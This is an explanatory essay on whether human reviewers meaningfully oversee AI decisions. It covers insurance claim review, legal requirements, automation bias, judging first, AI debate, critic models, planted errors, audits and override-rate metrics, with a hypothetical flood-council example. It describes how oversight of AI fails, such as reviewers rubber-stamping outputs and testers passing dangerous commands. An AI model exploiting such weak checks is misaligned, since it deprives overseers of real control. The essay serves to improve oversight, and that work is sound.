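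California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers to let software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or other licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues must decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a claim, which is hardly enough time to consider these things.

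These laws and rulings point to much the same requirements.

| What the reviewer needs | Where the law asks for it | How a reviewer might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to depart from the machine | AI Act; EU guidance on Article 22 | Her manager reverses every override |
| Competence | AI Act; California | A skin specialist reviews heart operations |
| Information | California | She sees a score but not the file |
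| Time | Only by implication | She has a few seconds for each case |

None of these rules sets a minimum time per case, although a reviewer without time can't use her authority, competence or information. The rules don't cover motivation either. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites a philosophical account in which an effective overseer must also be in control of herself, for instance not exhausted, and must want to do the job properly. A well-qualified doctor whose bonus depends on how many files she closes might meet every requirement in the table and still sign files without reading them.

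### Can a weak check do harm?

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiment with Chen, thinks that rules like these can make matters worse. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that they rely on oversight that people mostly can't provide. An agency can then use the promise of human review to justify a flawed tool, and blame the employee who failed to catch the tool's mistake. Green wants agencies to show that a tool suits the decision, and that the planned oversight works, before they adopt it. The public should then be able to examine that evidence and reject the tool.

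Wilson and colleagues argue that the law can encourage companies to exaggerate what their reviewers do. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, left out systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim that a human was involved without saying what that person did. They also blame the word "loop", which has two meanings. In a robot's control loop, a controller receives information from sensors and uses it to change what the robot does. But a friend who promises to keep you in the loop is only promising to keep you informed. A company can therefore say that an employee is "in the loop" when she only receives information, and its customers may think she controls the outcome.

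Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence there is for that effect. Green's proposal would require agencies to answer these questions before they start using the tool, when they can still easily choose a different one.

A defender of human review can reply that a weak check is better than none. Anthropic's testers let most of the dangerous commands through, but they still refused 13.6% of them. Green's pessimism about reviewers is also too sweeping, since child-welfare workers in Allegheny County corrected some faulty scores and the judge in Dane County did better than the recommendations.

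Who is right depends partly on whether an agency accepts a worse tool because an employee will review its output. Suppose the agency would run a tool unsupervised only if it made mistakes in 2% of cases, but accepts one that makes them in 3% if an employee reviews it. If she catches 14% of the mistakes and introduces none, about 2.6% of cases still go wrong, more than with the better tool and no reviewer. She would have to catch more than a third of the mistakes to bring the rate below 2%. But if the agency would have used the worse tool anyway, even catching 14% helps.

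### Judging first

If a reviewer has to record her own answer before she sees the AI's, she can't simply copy it, and she has something to compare it with. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar requirements, such as making people wait for the AI's suggestion. These requirements did more to stop people from following wrong suggestions than explanations of the AI's reasoning did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

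Judging first did not improve doctors' overall accuracy in the heart-sound experiment. It can also make people stubborn. When Riccardo Fogliato and others tested 19 veterinary radiologists in 2022, those who had recorded an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

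The method requires that the reviewer can form her own view. Few councillors could estimate how high the river will rise, but before they see a ranking, all of them could write down how much community they would give up for a given gain in safety. If a councillor gives safety more weight by the time of the vote, the others can ask her what she learned that changed her mind. If she can't say, the AI's report may have influenced her without giving her a reason.

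### Showing options instead of a recommendation

An AI can also show the evidence for and against each option without recommending one. In a 2024 study, Thao Le, Tim Miller and colleagues asked people to judge house prices. Those who received evidence about each possible price range made more accurate decisions than those who received a recommendation, and relied on the AI less. But they were also slightly more likely to ignore the AI when it was right.

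House prices have a correct answer, but a similar display could help with choices that depend on values. The flood council could move a slider for the weight on safety and watch the ranking change. The display could also show how large an error in an estimate would change the result. At a weight of 0.5, river restoration leads by 5 points, so the two options would tie if the AI had underestimated the wall's safety by 10 points. If no option came out clearly ahead, the display could report a hard choice, as the Parity Model is meant to do.

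A slider won't show a plan that the AI dropped before the meeting. A councillor who already favours the wall can also adjust the weight until the wall wins, then say that it reflects her values. This is harder if she writes down the weight before using the slider.

### Reasons for saying yes

Organisations often ask for a reason only when someone departs from the machine's recommendation, which makes agreeing easier. Agreeing may also be safer for the reviewer, who can blame the software if she accepts a faulty recommendation but has only herself to blame if she wrongly overrides a good one. McClune complains that the AI Act requires a person who can override the system, while "the systems penalize exactly that person". If reviewers had to give reasons whether they agreed or disagreed, disagreeing would at least no longer involve more paperwork.

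The best evidence for this remedy is indirect. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which people did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid. Those who expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. This suggests that people check more carefully when they might have to justify agreeing, but the experiment did not test a box on a form.

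People asked for a reason can enter a stock phrase or let a chatbot write one. McClune cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded the answers of OpenAI's models lost the work because they used AI to do it. A more specific question would be harder to answer automatically. For example, a councillor who votes for the sea wall could be required to name what she most regrets giving up, or one fact about the town that the AI's report left out.

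### A second AI that argues the other side

If an AI's report favours the sea wall, the council could have a second AI argue for river restoration. Making that case would involve looking for whatever the first AI left out, and the second AI could search much faster than a councillor. The councillors could then judge between the two arguments.

In "AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims" (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Some judged the claims after two AI systems had argued opposite sides, and others after talking to a single AI adviser. Judgements were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with the debates than with the adviser. The debates helped sceptics less than people who already held mainstream beliefs, because sceptics had more mistaken beliefs to correct.

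A 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues found a larger effect. People answered questions about a story they couldn't see, and they were right 88% of the time after reading a debate between AIs that could see it, compared with 60% without a debate. They could also tell which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. But in a 2022 study by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, people did no better on difficult reading questions when they saw arguments for both answers.

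A simpler approach is to have the second AI list faults in the first one's work. OpenAI tried this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in code. People wrote more thorough reviews with its help than alone, but it also reported bugs that weren't there. A reviewer therefore has to spend time checking the critic as well.

These experiments had answers that researchers could mark right or wrong. A debate about how much a neighbourhood is worth has no answer key, so nobody can run the same test on it. Two good advocates might help the councillors understand what they would give up under each plan. They might also make a poor plan look as good as a better one, because each plan gets equal time. If both AIs learned from the same records, neither may mention the elderly resident whose neighbours check on her.

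### Planted errors and audits

People miss things more often when they rarely find anything. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for a target. People missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. People who review an accurate AI's work also rarely find errors. An employer can add known errors to the work they review, which gives them something to find and lets the employer count how many they catch. Airports already do this by inserting images of weapons into screeners' X-ray images.

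Reviewers who are tested with planted errors may learn to recognise those instead of the real ones. If every planted error is a denied claim with an obviously wrong diagnosis code, doctors will check the codes and miss a subtler mistake in a patient's history. More frequent errors also make people suspicious, which leads them to reject more of the machine's correct answers. The system also has to withdraw any planted error that a reviewer misses, or a real patient could lose her treatment because of an invented denial.

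Audits can catch mistakes that nobody planted. Managers usually look at overrides, because disagreements stand out, but a careless reviewer's mistakes will be among the cases where she agreed with the machine. An auditor can take a random sample of those cases and ask another reviewer to decide them without seeing the machine's answer or the first reviewer's. If the second reviewer disagrees with 20 of 200 decisions, a supervisor can read those 20 files to check whether the first reviewer was wrong. Each second review takes as much work as the first should have, so an employer who cut review to save money has little incentive to pay for it.

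### Fewer cases

A caseload limit most directly addresses reviewers' shortage of time when machines work faster than they do. It may not be enough on its own, since most participants in the heart-sound experiment missed the AI's decline even though they had plenty of time.

How reviewers use their time also matters. Faas and colleagues gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or making sure students close to a grade boundary got a fair result. This was a design workshop, so it doesn't show which approach catches the most errors.

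Concentrating on borderline cases makes sense when a small correction could change the outcome. But a reviewer who checked only those cases would miss an excellent answer that the AI had confidently given zero, so she could also check a few cases chosen at random. The employer also has to keep the workload limit when work piles up, because reviewers need it most then.

### How to expose an empty decision point

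If reviewers rarely override an AI, that is a reason to look closer at whether they matter, but it doesn't prove that they don't. Hennis, a consultant, suggests that a reviewer should reach a different outcome "often enough to prove the route is real". But if an AI is wrong in one case out of a thousand, a perfect reviewer will override it only 0.1% of the time. The AI may also have learned the reviewer's standards from her earlier decisions, in which case she influences its proposals without having to reject them.

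A higher override rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careful either. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers, and gets 30 wrong. Two reviewers each override it 30 times.

| | Mistakes corrected | Right answers changed to wrong ones | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Attentive reviewer | 24 | 6 | 12 |
| Reviewer who overrides at random | 1 | 29 | 58 |

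Two reviewers can have the same override rate of 3%, even though one cuts the number of mistakes by more than half and the other nearly doubles it. If managers set a target for overrides, they may get more reviewers who add mistakes.

Comparing override rates for easy and difficult cases is more informative. An employer could call a case difficult if experienced reviewers disagree about it without seeing the AI's answer. Someone who overrides 1% of the easy cases and 10% of the difficult ones is probably reading them, while someone who overrides 3% of both may not be. The AI's own confidence would be a poor measure of difficulty, because cases where the AI is confident but wrong would count as easy.

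Records of how long a review took are better for detecting bad reviews than for confirming good ones. If a file takes three minutes to read and a doctor closes it after ten seconds, she hasn't read it, but even if she keeps it open for four minutes, she may have been doing something else. Her employer can learn more by checking whether she spends longer on complicated files than on simple ones.

None of these measures shows whether people's values affect the result. The flood council could test this with a practice exercise in which the organisers vary both the weight councillors must apply and the plan the AI recommends. The organisers can leave out relocation, because it doesn't win at either of the weights below.

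| Weight on safety | AI recommends | Council that applies the weight | Council that follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | River restoration | River restoration | River restoration |
| 0.5 | Sea wall | **River restoration** | **Sea wall** |
| 0.7 | River restoration | **Sea wall** | **River restoration** |
| 0.7 | Sea wall | Sea wall | Sea wall |

In ordinary use, the AI would apply the council's weight correctly, so only the first and last rows would occur, and the two councils would make identical decisions and never override anything. The exercise can reveal the difference between them because it includes recommendations that don't fit the weight, which nobody should slip into a real vote. The organisers also have to choose weights that call for different plans. If they used 0.60 and 0.75, the sea wall would rank first both times, and a council that ignored the weights could still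 pass.
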